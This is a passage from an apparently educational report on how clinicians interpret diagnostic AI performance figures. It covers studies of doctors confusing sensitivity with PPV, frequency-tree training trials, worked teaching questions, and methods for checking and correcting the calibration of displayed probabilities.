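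*Efficacy of an Automated Pulmonary Embolism (PE) Detection Algorithm* reports on a commercial AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. Its accuracy was 90.0% on 130 scans that doctors had ordered to look for clots and 90.5% on 63 scans ordered for other reasons. But it found 8 of the 15 clots in the first group and only 1 of the 7 in the second. A likely reason is that radiographers time the injected dye to show the lung arteries only when they are looking for clots. With so few clots, chance alone would produce a gap this wide roughly one time in ten. If the gap is real, an all-clear is much less informative on the second kind of scan. In that group, 11.1% of all patients had a clot, as did 9.7% of those the tool cleared.

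The same can happen to human readers. In *Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening*, health workers in Bangladesh and Uganda first judged stored images of the cervix and later examined women in the field. Measured against the opinion of an expert panel, their sensitivity fell from 80% (28 of 35) to 62.5% (20 of 32), and their specificity from 81% to 79%. Their PPV fell much further, from 76% on the stored images to 31% in the field. Most of that fall came from the lower prevalence of abnormalities, which was 42% in the stored images and 13% among the women. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, the PPV would still have dropped to 39%. The AI device's PPV in the field was 20%.

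Before using a published sensitivity and specificity, a reader should check that the study's patients came to be tested in the same way as hers, and that the study used the same threshold and software version as she does. She should also check how the study determined the correct diagnosis, because the same tool can have a different measured sensitivity when compared with biopsy results than with a panel's opinion.

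### How clinicians do at this task

Researchers have been asking clinicians to do this calculation since 1978, when Casscells and colleagues asked about a disease that affects one person in 1,000. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* reports that 18% of those they asked got it right.

In the 1990s, the psychologists Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave doctors similar problems. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues, 2023) reports that the doctors gave the right answer 10% of the time when the problems used percentages and 46% of the time when they used natural frequencies. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* lists other studies in which natural frequencies helped patients, judges and managers.

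Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015), in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, reviewed 24 studies of this kind. In the 13 that reported how many participants worked out the chance of disease correctly, the figure ranged from 0% to 61%. Most people's estimates were too high. In one study, 56% of the doctors put the chance of disease higher after a *negative* result than before the test. Experience did not reliably help, and in one study newly qualified doctors did better than experienced ones (29% correct against 15%). Whiting and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies because there is no accepted method for doing so.

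Likelihood ratios shorten the arithmetic, but they were the least familiar measure. In one study, 76% of participants could define sensitivity and 17% could define a positive likelihood ratio. Giving people likelihood ratios improved their estimates in three studies and worsened them in three others. Showing the ratios as a picture helped in both studies that tried it.

Morgan and colleagues surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care, a little over half of them doctors in training. Each respondent read four short cases and estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Their estimates were too high at every stage. In the case of a woman with chest pain, the median estimate after a positive stress test was 70%, but the evidence supports 2% to 11%.

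Comparing the estimates before and after a test shows where people went wrong. For a 45-year-old woman having a routine mammogram, the median starting estimate was 5%, about 20 times too high. After a positive mammogram, the median estimate was 50%, when the correct answer was 3% to 9%. Starting from 5%, the calculation does give about 50%, so the mistake was mostly in the starting estimate. For the stress test, the median starting estimate was 10%, and a positive result should have raised it to about 20%. People who answered 70% overestimated how much a positive result on such a weak test should raise the chance.

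An expert panel used the literature to choose the "correct" answers for these cases, and another panel might have chosen differently. That problem does not affect the survey's abstract question, a version of the 1978 question. It gave all the numbers, including a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The correct answer is again 2%, and the median answer was 95%.

Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul, using three of the same cases in adapted form and three new ones. The median answer to the abstract question was again 95%. After a positive smear test for cervical cancer, the physicians put the chance of cancer at 50%, while the evidence-based figure was 0.14%. Their closest estimate was for COVID-19 after a positive PCR test, at 99% against an evidence-based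 95%, but in that case the disease was already likely before the test.

### Giving the sensitivity as the chance of disease

Overestimating a patient's starting chance of disease is a serious mistake, but it differs from reading a tool's performance figure as the patient's chance of disease. The 1-in-1,000 question does not isolate the second mistake very well either. People who answered 95% gave the test's specificity rather than its sensitivity, which was 100%, perhaps because they took "5% of healthy people test positive" to mean that 5% of positive results are wrong.

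Lakhlifi and colleagues ran a better test of the confusion, an online quiz for French-speaking medical students and doctors. The question about a COVID-19 antigen test reached 681 people. The test had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and the disease was rare enough that the chance of infection after a positive result was 26%. Only 15% of participants answered within five percentage points of 26%. Another 38% answered within a point of the sensitivity, and 11% within a point of the specificity.

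Participants also rated how sure they were of their answers, out of 100. Those who answered correctly averaged 86, those who gave the sensitivity averaged 84, and those who gave the specificity averaged 93. People who were wrong in other ways averaged 71. So the people who gave the sensitivity or specificity did not notice their mistake, and they were less likely than the others who got it wrong to say they would look for help in a real case.

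Knowing the definitions was not enough to prevent the error. About three quarters of those who answered the question on PPV chose its correct definition, but a third of those who chose correctly still gave the sensitivity when asked to calculate a PPV. Participants with more training in statistics did no better on the calculation. The sample was not random, since the researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and social media, but volunteers for a statistics quiz are unlikely to be worse at statistics than their colleagues.

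The two figures are linked by a short formula that shows when the swap does harm:

PPV = sensitivity × (number of ill people ÷ number of flagged people)

Sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) are equal only when the tool flags as many people as are ill. In the antigen question, there were roughly 140 positive results for every 40 infected people, so the sensitivity was more than three times the PPV. A clinic can quickly check a tool's PPV by multiplying its sensitivity by the share of patients who have the disease, then dividing by the share it flags. If a tool with 90% sensitivity flags 18% of patients and about 10% have the disease, its PPV is about 50%.

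These surveys show that many clinicians make this mistake when a question gives them a figure, but none of the surveys showed clinicians an AI tool. A later section covers experiments in which clinicians saw AI output.

### Whether natural frequencies help

Researchers have studied natural frequencies more than any other remedy. On a version of the Casscells question that used counts of people, 72% answered correctly, compared with 18% in the original study. In two studies that Whiting and colleagues reviewed, health professionals took about 25% longer with probabilities than with natural frequencies. Adding a picture also helped in one randomized trial, where 23% of answers were correct with probabilities alone, 48% with natural frequencies alone, 68% with probabilities and a picture, and 73% with natural frequencies and a picture.

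The effect is smaller when researchers pool the evidence. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which about 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. In the French survey, natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 21%. But 36% of people who saw natural frequencies still gave the sensitivity as their answer, compared with 41% of those who saw percentages, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw natural frequencies were also slightly more confident, whether they were right or wrong.

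Researchers disagree about why natural frequencies help. Some think people learn about the world by counting events as they happen, so counts suit the way they think. Others think the format leaves less arithmetic to do. "Nine of the ten ill people test positive" already combines the prevalence with the sensitivity, so the reader only has to add and divide. The second explanation matters in practice because a brochure that gives "90% sensitivity" leaves the reader to combine it with the prevalence. Natural frequencies also require a prevalence, so a manufacturer who prints them has to choose one, and it may be wrong for the buyer's clinic.

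Clinicians therefore need to learn to convert percentages into counts themselves. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a training session for 160 gynaecologists. The share who could work out the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram rose from 21% before the session to 87% afterwards.

Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, tested a one-hour class on 577 German medical students. After ten minutes of explanation, groups of four spent half an hour drawing frequency trees from real figures for common tests, and a discussion followed. A frequency tree splits 1,000 people into ill and well, then splits each group by test result. The share of correct answers rose from 36% to 64% on a problem stated in probabilities, and from 68% to 89% on one stated in natural frequencies.

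Neither test problem was about medicine (one involved poisonous mushrooms, the other men in a choir), so the students had to apply the method to a new subject. But they answered the same two problems before and after the class, and the study had no control group or later follow-up test. The choir problem may also have been easier, which would exaggerate the advantage of natural frequencies.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students’ estimation*, ran a stricter test in South Korea. They randomly assigned 231 medical students to watch one of two 15-minute videos, one teaching frequency trees and the other the formula for Bayes' rule. All the test questions gave percentages. The results were:

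| | Frequency trees | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Before the video | 69% correct | 69% |
| Straight after | 87% | 86% |
| One month later | 72% | 68% |
| Non-medical problems, one month later | 76% | 71% |

The two methods did about equally well, but most of the gain was gone within a month. By then neither group was reliably better than before the video. Some of the drop may be because the students took the first two tests in a supervised computer lab and the last one at home, and because about a quarter of them didn't take the last one. The scores on non-medical problems, about faulty materials and tax returns, can't show that the training transferred, because nobody had tested the students on such problems before the videos.

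Among students who had never had a class on test accuracy, those who learned trees got 75% right a month later, against 59% for those who learned the formula. On the non-medical problems, the scores were 83% and 66%. Among students who had taken such a class and had answered both starting questions correctly, the formula did better (85% against 77%). Kim and colleagues suggest teaching trees early, before students get used to the formula. However, the formula video also explained its terms with a table of counts, so the study did not compare trees with the formula alone. The Korean students also started from an unusually high level, so a class of beginners might gain more.

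The evidence supports teaching frequency trees and revisiting them later. A single session reliably improves scores that day, but none of these trials showed that it changes what a doctor does with a flagged patient a year later. AHRQ recommends repeated practice with immediate feedback, including in educational games. It cites one game that led to lasting improvement in how emergency doctors triaged injured patients, though that game did not teach probability.

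### A curriculum for clinical algorithms

Katherine Goodman, Adam Rodman and Daniel Morgan, who led the American survey, proposed a curriculum in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2023. As Medical Xpress' *AI transformation of medicine* (2023) describes it, the plan has three parts:

1. Early in medical school, students learn about probability and uncertainty, with pictures to make them intuitive, and learn to interpret sensitivity and specificity for both tests and algorithms.
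2. Students learn to use an algorithm's prediction in a decision, which includes knowing the setting it works in and spotting facts about the patient that it may have missed.
3. Students and doctors apply algorithms to individual patients, change the inputs to see how the prediction moves, and practise explaining the result to patients.

The first part covers performance figures for a group and the other two cover predictions for one patient, so a course like this would have to explain the difference. The proposal was a perspective article, and no trial had tested the curriculum.

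Heslin (2026), in *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, describes a way to do the second and third parts on a ward. In one of her invented cases, a trainee plans to send a man with pneumonia home with tablets, but an AI system advises admission because it estimates a 23% chance that home treatment will fail. The supervisor has the trainee set out both judgments, then asks what information the system used, what it may have left out, and how the trainee would justify the final decision to the patient. Nobody has yet tested the method. A supervisor could also ask how many of the patients who get a score of 23% turn out to need admission.

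### Testing skill instead of asking about it

Many surveys of medical students' readiness for AI ask them to rate themselves. *AI Literacy Among Chinese Medical Students* (Li, Tsuei and Wu), one of the largest, covered 80,355 students at 109 medical schools in 2024 (its abstract gives 80,335). The average score for AI knowledge was 76 out of 100, based on four items on which students rated their own proficiency in basic AI concepts, machine learning tools, medical data analysis and ethics as low, medium or high. The students did not have to interpret an output or calculate anything.

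A score like that measures how students feel about their knowledge, and it is a poor guide to whether they can interpret a flag. In a study of general practitioners that Whiting and colleagues included, 13 of 50 said that they understood sensitivity, specificity and PPV, but when the researchers interviewed them, only one could define any of the three. Similarly, in the French survey, the people who gave the sensitivity as the answer were as sure of themselves as the people who were right.

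In a good test question, each wrong method gives a different wrong answer. The tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is unsuitable because an answer of "90%" could come from the sensitivity, the specificity or the accuracy. The three questions below avoid this problem. Asking students how sure they are of each answer also helps a teacher find those who are confidently wrong.

**Question 1.** A tool that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity. In one emergency department, 20% of patients who get a chest X-ray have pneumonia. The tool flags a patient there, and you know nothing else about him. What is the chance that he has pneumonia?

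A patient the tool flags has about a 44% chance of having pneumonia. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have pneumonia, and the tool flags 190 of them. It also flags 240 of the 800 without it, so 190 of the 430 flagged patients, or 44%, have pneumonia. As a check, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or 3.17. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives odds of 0.79 to 1, which is again 44%.

| Student's answer | Probable mistake |
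|---|---|
| 95% | Gave the sensitivity |
| 75% | Gave the accuracy (190 + 560 correct results out of 1,000) |
| 70% | Gave the specificity |
| 65% | Subtracted the false positive rate from the sensitivity |
| 20% | Gave the prevalence and ignored the flag |
| 19% | Divided the 190 ill, flagged patients by all 1,000 patients instead of by the 430 flagged |

Kim and colleagues used the sensitivity, the prevalence and the subtraction as wrong options in their multiple-choice test because earlier research had found that these were the most common errors. They left out the mistake in the last row.

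**Question 2.** A tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A doctor estimates from a patient's symptoms and examination that she has a 70% chance of having the disease. The tool does not flag her. Can the doctor tell her there is a 90% chance that she doesn't have it?

The answer is no, because her chance of disease is still about 21%. Of 1,000 patients like her, 700 are ill and 300 are well. The tool misses 70 of the ill patients and correctly leaves 270 of the well ones unflagged, so 70 of the 340 unflagged patients are ill. A student who answers yes has mistaken the tool's sensitivity, specificity or accuracy for the chance that this all-clear is right.

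**Question 3.** A tool is advertised as 90% accurate. For the patient in front of you, it shows "probability of pneumonia: 30%". A study at your hospital found that these probabilities match how often patients turn out to have pneumonia. If you know nothing else about this patient, what is the chance that he has pneumonia?

The patient's chance of pneumonia is 30%, because the hospital's study shows that about 30 of every 100 patients with this reading have it. The tool's overall accuracy doesn't change this figure. A student who answers 90% has mistaken the tool's accuracy across the whole group for this patient's chance. One who answers 27% has multiplied 30% by 90%, wrongly reducing the patient's chance to account for the tool's accuracy.

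## Checking whether displayed probabilities match what happens

A displayed probability is worth relying on only if someone has tested its calibration. *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most public tests of radiology AI measure how well a tool separates ill patients from well ones and ignore calibration, even though clinicians read the probabilities as risks. It warns that overconfident false alarms can encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's advice when it is wrong.

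### How to run the check

1. Choose patients from the setting where clinicians will use the tool, leaving out anyone whose records the developers used to build it. Include patients the tool does not flag.
2. Save the probability displayed for each patient, and the software version, before anyone knows the diagnosis.
3. Confirm every patient's diagnosis with the same reference standard, whatever the tool displayed. If only flagged patients get the definitive test, nobody will find the 10 cases among the 820 unflagged patients in the running example, and a correct 1.2% will look too high.
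4. Sort the patients by displayed probability and divide them into groups, usually five or ten of equal size.
5. For each group, work out the average displayed probability and the share of patients who had the disease.
6. Plot the displayed figure on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis.

The result is a *calibration plot*, which machine learning researchers also call a reliability diagram. If the tool is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the predicted risk was too high for that group, and a point above it means the predicted risk was too low.

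The plot's appearance depends partly on where the groups begin and end, so Van Calster and colleagues recommend also drawing a smooth curve fitted to the individual patients' data, with confidence intervals. They consider the plot the most useful check of calibration because a tool can overstate risk in one range and understate it in another, which a single summary number would not show. When they tested ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, on 894 women, the curve was almost entirely above the diagonal. The displayed probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 of the women had cancer.

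### Same flags, wrong probabilities

Suppose the manufacturer of the tool in the 1,000-patient example releases a new version that shows 99%, 90% and 60% for the patients who used to get 80%, 50% and 20%, and changes nothing else.

| Old display | New display | Patients | Have the disease | Observed share | Error in new display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 19 points |
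| 50% | 90% | 60 | 30 | 50% | 40 points |
| 20% | 60% | 60 | 12 | 20% | 40 points |
| About 1.2% | About 1.2% | 820 | 10 | 1.2% | 0 |

Every performance figure in the brochure stays the same, as it did for the faulty version that displayed a tenth of each probability. The tool flags the same 180 patients and ranks all 1,000 in the same order, so sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are still 90%, PPV is 50% and AUC is 0.92.

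The error matters when a doctor bases a decision on the probability itself. Suppose a drug has serious side effects and is worth giving only when the chance of disease is at least 60%. Doctors following the old version would treat 60 patients, including 12 without the disease, while those following the new version would treat 180, including 90 without it.

Accuracy can fall when the probabilities improve, so a buyer who compares two versions of a tool on accuracy could choose the one with the worse probabilities. After Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities, using a method explained in the next section, its AUC was still 0.911 but its accuracy at the 10% threshold dropped from 79% to 69%. ADNEX's original probabilities were too low, so the correction moved more women above 10%, including many with benign tumours.

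### Four summary numbers

A calibration plot is hard to quote in a sentence, so researchers also report summary numbers. Here they are for the two versions of the example tool:

| Measure | Ideal value | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.044 | 0.065 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 5.9% |
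| Accuracy | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| AUC | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The *calibration intercept* and *calibration slope* use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. For a displayed probability p, the log-odds are L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. An analyst then fits two logistic regressions to the patients' actual diagnoses:

log-odds of disease = a + L (a is the intercept)

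log-odds of disease = c + b × L (b is the slope)

The calibration intercept measures whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall. A negative intercept means they are too high. At −2.0, the tool would have to divide every patient's odds by about seven to predict the right number of cases. The calibration slope measures whether the probabilities are too spread out or too close together. A slope below 1 means they are too close to 0% and 100%, which often happens when developers fit a complicated model to too few patients. A slope above 1 means they are too close together.

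Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper on calibration describes a model with both faults. Researchers built it to estimate the risk of narrowed heart arteries, using 5,677 patients at 18 centres, and tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the model overstated the risk and its probabilities were too extreme. Readers should check what a positive intercept means in each paper. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes it as overestimation, the opposite of what the formula above gives.

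The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the displayed probability and the outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for one without it:

Brier score = sum of (p − y)² over all patients ÷ number of patients

A lower Brier score is better, but a low score can just reflect a rare disease. A tool that gave every patient a probability equal to the prevalence would score prevalence × (1 − prevalence), which is 0.25 for a disease that half the patients have and 0.09 for one that a tenth have. To adjust for this, analysts divide the tool's score by that baseline and subtract the result from 1. This gives 0.51 for the old version of the example tool and 0.27 for the new one. The Brier score also depends on both calibration and the ability to separate ill patients from well ones, so a buyer can't tell from a poor score which of the two is weak.

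The *expected calibration error* (ECE) comes straight from the groups on the plot. For each group, take the gap between the average displayed probability and the observed share, ignoring its sign, and weight it by the group's share of the patients:

ECE = sum over groups of (patients in group ÷ all patients) × |average displayed probability − observed share|

For the new version, this is 0.06 × 19 + 0.06 × 40 + 0.06 × 40 + 0.82 × 0 = 5.9 percentage points.

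Some papers instead report the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the tool is perfectly calibrated. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of patients with cirrhosis and internal bleeding, takes a p-value above 0.05 as a sign of good calibration. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the test. It often misses serious miscalibration in small studies and detects trivial errors in very large ones, and the p-value doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

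### Why an ECE of 6% can hide an error of 33 points

Like accuracy, the ECE is calculated over the whole tested group. The new version's ECE is 5.9%, but its probabilities are off by an average of 33 points for the 180 flagged patients and by almost nothing for the other 820. A clinician who takes the ECE to mean that one patient's probability is usually within about six points of the truth is again applying a group figure to an individual. A manufacturer could avoid much of this problem by also publishing the ECE for flagged patients alone.

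*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested programs that classify patients' clinical conditions. In every family of models, calibration error was much higher for positive cases than for negative cases, regardless of how many groups the researchers used to calculate it.

The ECE can also miss errors in opposite directions, because they can cancel within a group, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. Suppose a tool displays a 72% probability of illness for 60 patients, of whom 48 are ill, and 78% for another 60, of whom 42 are ill. If all 120 patients are in one group, the average displayed probability and the share who are ill are both 75%. The ECE is then zero, even though the tool gave the higher probability to the patients who were less often ill. Using narrower groups reduces this problem, but each group then has fewer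 patients and more random error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) calls the number of groups a critical choice, so two ECEs are hard to compare unless the researchers grouped the patients in the same way.

Chance also raises the ECE. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that the usual estimate comes out above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because random gaps between displayed and observed figures count as error in either direction. If a perfectly calibrated tool shows 50% for each of 60 patients, the observed share will typically miss 50% by about five percentage points, compared with under two for 600 patients.

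The upward bias in calibration summaries is larger for small groups, which can mislead fairness checks. According to *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026), a tool can look worse calibrated for a minority of patients only because the study includes fewer of them. Comparing subgroups therefore requires a correction for sample size, or at least confidence intervals on each subgroup's plot.

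### How many patients a calibration study needs

A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without it when estimating the AUC and the calibration slope, and 200 of each when plotting a calibration curve. If one patient in ten has the disease, finding 200 cases means testing about 2,000 people.

Even 100 patients may be too few to check a tool's calibration. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) used a model that predicts which adults in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. They simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, in which the model was perfectly calibrated by design. Where the model displayed 90%, the observed share of patients who deteriorated still ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. Where it displayed less than 5%, the share ranged from 0% to about 30%. A hospital that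 ran only one of those studies could easily have concluded that a well-calibrated tool was badly calibrated.

Riley and colleagues calculated that estimating this model's slope reasonably precisely would require 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated, while a precise AUC would require only 347 patients. At 949 patients, the simulated curves differed by 5 to 15 points over most of the range. At 466 patients, roughly what the 200-case rule requires, they differed by 15 to 20 points. Increasing the sample from 949 to 2,137 patients brought only a modest improvement. These numbers apply to one model in one population, and Riley and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size for each study with their free software.

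*External validation of clinical prediction models* has similar results for a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg. With about 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide on average, so a perfectly calibrated model, whose true slope is 1, could easily come out at 0.8 or 1.2. With about 200 cases, the interval was still 0.33 wide. The interval for the AUC was only 0.09 wide at about 100 cases, so a study can be large enough to estimate the AUC precisely but too small to check the displayed probabilities.

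The 1,000 patients in the running example are also too few for a precise check. If the tool displays 80% for 60 patients and 48 of them are ill, the true share of such patients who are ill could plausibly be from 68% to 88%.

### Calibration of the chosen label and of each disease

Many AI papers report calibration for the tool's confidence in the label it chose, not for the probability of any particular disease. They group predictions by confidence and count how many in each group were correct. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) lists this as a separate definition, "confidence calibration". A tool can pass this check while its probabilities for individual diseases are wrong.

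Suppose a tool labels 200 chest X-rays, each with 80% confidence. It labels 100 of them "pneumonia", and 60 of those labels are correct. It labels the other 100 "heart failure", and all of those are correct. Overall, 160 of the 200 labels (80%) are correct, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated. But a patient labelled "pneumonia, 80%" has a 60% chance of pneumonia.

Pooling the two labels also makes the overconfident version of the 1,000-patient tool look better calibrated than it is. The 60 patients shown 99% for disease are grouped with the 820 patients whom the tool calls well with 98.8% confidence. Of these 880 predictions, 858 (97.5%) are correct, and the average confidence is 98.8%. On a plot of confidence in the label, the group's point is almost on the diagonal, although one in five of the 60 flagged patients is well.

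Checking only the probability of the diagnosis that the tool chose also leaves the other displayed probabilities untested. If a skin tool displays "harmless mole, 85%; melanoma, 10%", the doctor may care most about the 10%. A tool that reports on several diseases therefore needs a calibration plot for each one, and enough cases of each disease to draw it.

### MedJev

*MedJev* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes medical images and a question, scores two to seven possible answers, and picks the one with the highest score. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so each answer has a confidence. The researchers tested the program on 36,286 cases.

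MedJev answered 62.33% of the cases correctly. It was correct on 92.67% of the 14.4% of cases where it was most confident, and on about 57% of the rest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could let the program answer only when its confidence is high and refer the other cases to a clinician. Overall accuracy would be a poor guide to either group. The 92.67% is also an average, and a prediction just above the confidence cut-off is probably less likely to be correct than that.

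MedJev's ECE was 6.18%, using 15 groups, close to the 5.9% of the overconfident tool in the invented example. An ECE of that size doesn't show that MedJev has the same fault, but it doesn't rule it out either. The average also covers very different tasks. About 92% of the cases were multiple-choice questions about figures in biomedical papers, some of them unrelated to diagnosis. Only 624 were children's chest X-rays that the program had to sort into normal and pneumonia. If MedJev's confidence were wrong by 50 points on every one of those X-rays, the ECE would rise by less than one point.

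Even the overall accuracy depends on how the tests are averaged. Zhang and colleagues' overall figure of 69.06% is an average of four tests, weighted equally. Accuracy was 94% on the X-rays, 68% on photographs of skin lesions and 52% on complex cases with several images.

The 6.18% measures confidence in the chosen label, so it doesn't show whether a probability of melanoma is right. On the skin photographs, MedJev recognised 146 of 171 melanomas, but it also labelled about a quarter of the 909 ordinary moles as melanoma, so no more than about 40% of its melanoma diagnoses were correct. Zhang and colleagues had weighted the training photographs so that every diagnosis counted equally. This helps a program catch uncommon cancers, but it tends to make their displayed probabilities higher than their actual frequency. A hospital would need a calibration plot for melanoma alone before showing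 that probability.

### Four levels of calibration

"Well calibrated" can mean several things. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels, and a tool that meets one of them also meets those above it in this table:

| Level | What must hold | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average displayed probability equals the prevalence | Compare predicted and observed numbers of cases |
| Weak | The probabilities are also neither too extreme nor too cautious on average | Intercept of 0 and slope of 1 |
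| Moderate | Among patients shown any given probability, that share have the disease | Calibration curve on the diagonal |
| Strong | The same holds for every combination of patient characteristics that the tool uses | Not achievable in practice |

A tool can easily meet mean calibration by accident. If the example tool displayed 99%, 50% and 1% to its three groups of 60, it would still predict exactly 100 cases among the 1,000 patients, because the overestimate in the top group would cancel the underestimate in the bottom group. Weak calibration, which requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, rules this out, but the calibration curve can still bend away from the diagonal.

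The kind of calibration described so far is called moderate calibration. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* writes it as P[Y=1 | S=r] = r, where S is the displayed risk and Y=1 means that the patient has the disease. This standard is hard to meet, but a tool that meets it may still be useless. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, a program that showed "10%" for every patient would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but would not help a doctor tell who was ill.

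Patients with the same calibrated score can have very different chances of having the disease, and sometimes those chances differ between groups that are easy to identify. Suppose the tool gives 60 patients a probability of 80%, and 28 of the 30 men and 20 of the 30 women have the disease. The 80% is right overall, but the figure is 93% for the men and 67% for the women.

The remedy is to draw a separate plot for each group that matters. Van Calster and colleagues drew one for premenopausal women and another for postmenopausal women. For the malnutrition tool, which was already in use in a large healthcare system, researchers compared calibration by race, gender, hospital, hospital type and insurance type.

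Calibration can't be plotted separately for every kind of patient. A tool with only ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 possible input combinations, and most hospitals would have very few patients with each. In *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, a collection of 2016 conference abstracts, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues therefore wrote that strong calibration "occurs only in utopia".

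### Whether one person has a probability

Suppose the tool above displays a probability of 80% for a woman. Her chance is 80% if we compare her with everyone who got that number, and 67% if we compare her only with the women who did. Adding her age or family history would give another figure. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. She belongs to many groups, each with its own rate of disease, and it isn't obvious which rate applies to her.

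Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, rejects the common assumption in medicine that each patient has a probability of her own, which a tool can estimate well or badly. If the assumption is right, a large difference between the risks that two sound methods give the same patient is statistical error, and better methods should reduce it.

Statistical theory offers some support for this view. To find out which performance measures reward correct probabilities, Van Calster and colleagues simulated patients whose true probability of disease came from a formula with four inputs, then let chance decide who had it. In that simulation, it makes sense to say that a tool was wrong about one patient's probability. The idea carries over to real patients in a limited form. Once we fix a list of inputs, the share of people with a patient's exact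 inputs who have the disease is a definite number, even if nobody knows it.

The opposing view is that a probability for one patient always describes a group. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, write that "truly individual risks do not exist", because using different inputs changes the group and therefore the risk. This argument is especially strong in diagnosis. A patient being scanned today either has the tumour or does not, so with enough relevant information, her probability would be 0% or 100%. Any figure in between depends on the information the tool was given.

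The disagreement is about whether one list of inputs is the right one. A defender of individual probabilities can say the right list is everything anyone knows about the patient, but that depends on which tests a doctor happened to order. Also, the more specific the description, the fewer similar patients there are to learn from. The tool then has to use a statistical model to make up for the missing data, and different models can give the same patient different probabilities.

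To measure how much risk estimates differ between models, Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and applied them all to the same 100 women. The models used the same six inputs but varied in statistical method, handling of measurements and missing data, the hospital that supplied the training data (Leuven, Rome or Malmö) and the random sample of patients. On average, they separated malignant from benign tumours very well, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93.

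The middle 95% of the estimates for an individual woman spanned 39 percentage points on average, even when each model had learned from 10,000 patients. For one woman, they spanned 99 points. At the usual 10% threshold for more extensive surgery, about 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about a typical patient. Increasing the training data from 400 to 10,000 patients cut the average spread from 22 points to 4 when only the random sample varied, but it hardly reduced the spread from the other choices.

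These results don't settle the philosophical question, because someone who believes in individual probabilities can treat the whole spread as error. Some of the models were trained on patients in Rome or Malmö and then made predictions for women in Leuven, which a careful developer would try to avoid. On the other hand, every model used the same six inputs, and changing those would probably have widened the spread. Malignant tumours were common in this group, at 37%, and the spread would usually be narrower for a rarer disease.

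Barreñada and colleagues still support using such a model if following it leads to better decisions on average, even though an equally good model might recommend the opposite for the same patient. They want doctors to consider this uncertainty when discussing a risk with a patient, and to treat the number as information for that discussion rather than as an instruction.

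## Correcting probabilities for a new hospital or population

A tool can be well calibrated where its developers tested it and still give wrong probabilities in the hospital that buys it. The usual cause is a difference in prevalence, or how common the illness is. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that developers often deliberately train medical models on groups more balanced than the patients the models will be used on. If half the patients in training were ill, the tool's probabilities will be far too high in a clinic where one in twenty is ill. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested neural networks on 30 medical imaging tasks while varying how common each diagnosis was, and found that calibration error generally grew as the proportions moved away from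 the balanced ones used in development.

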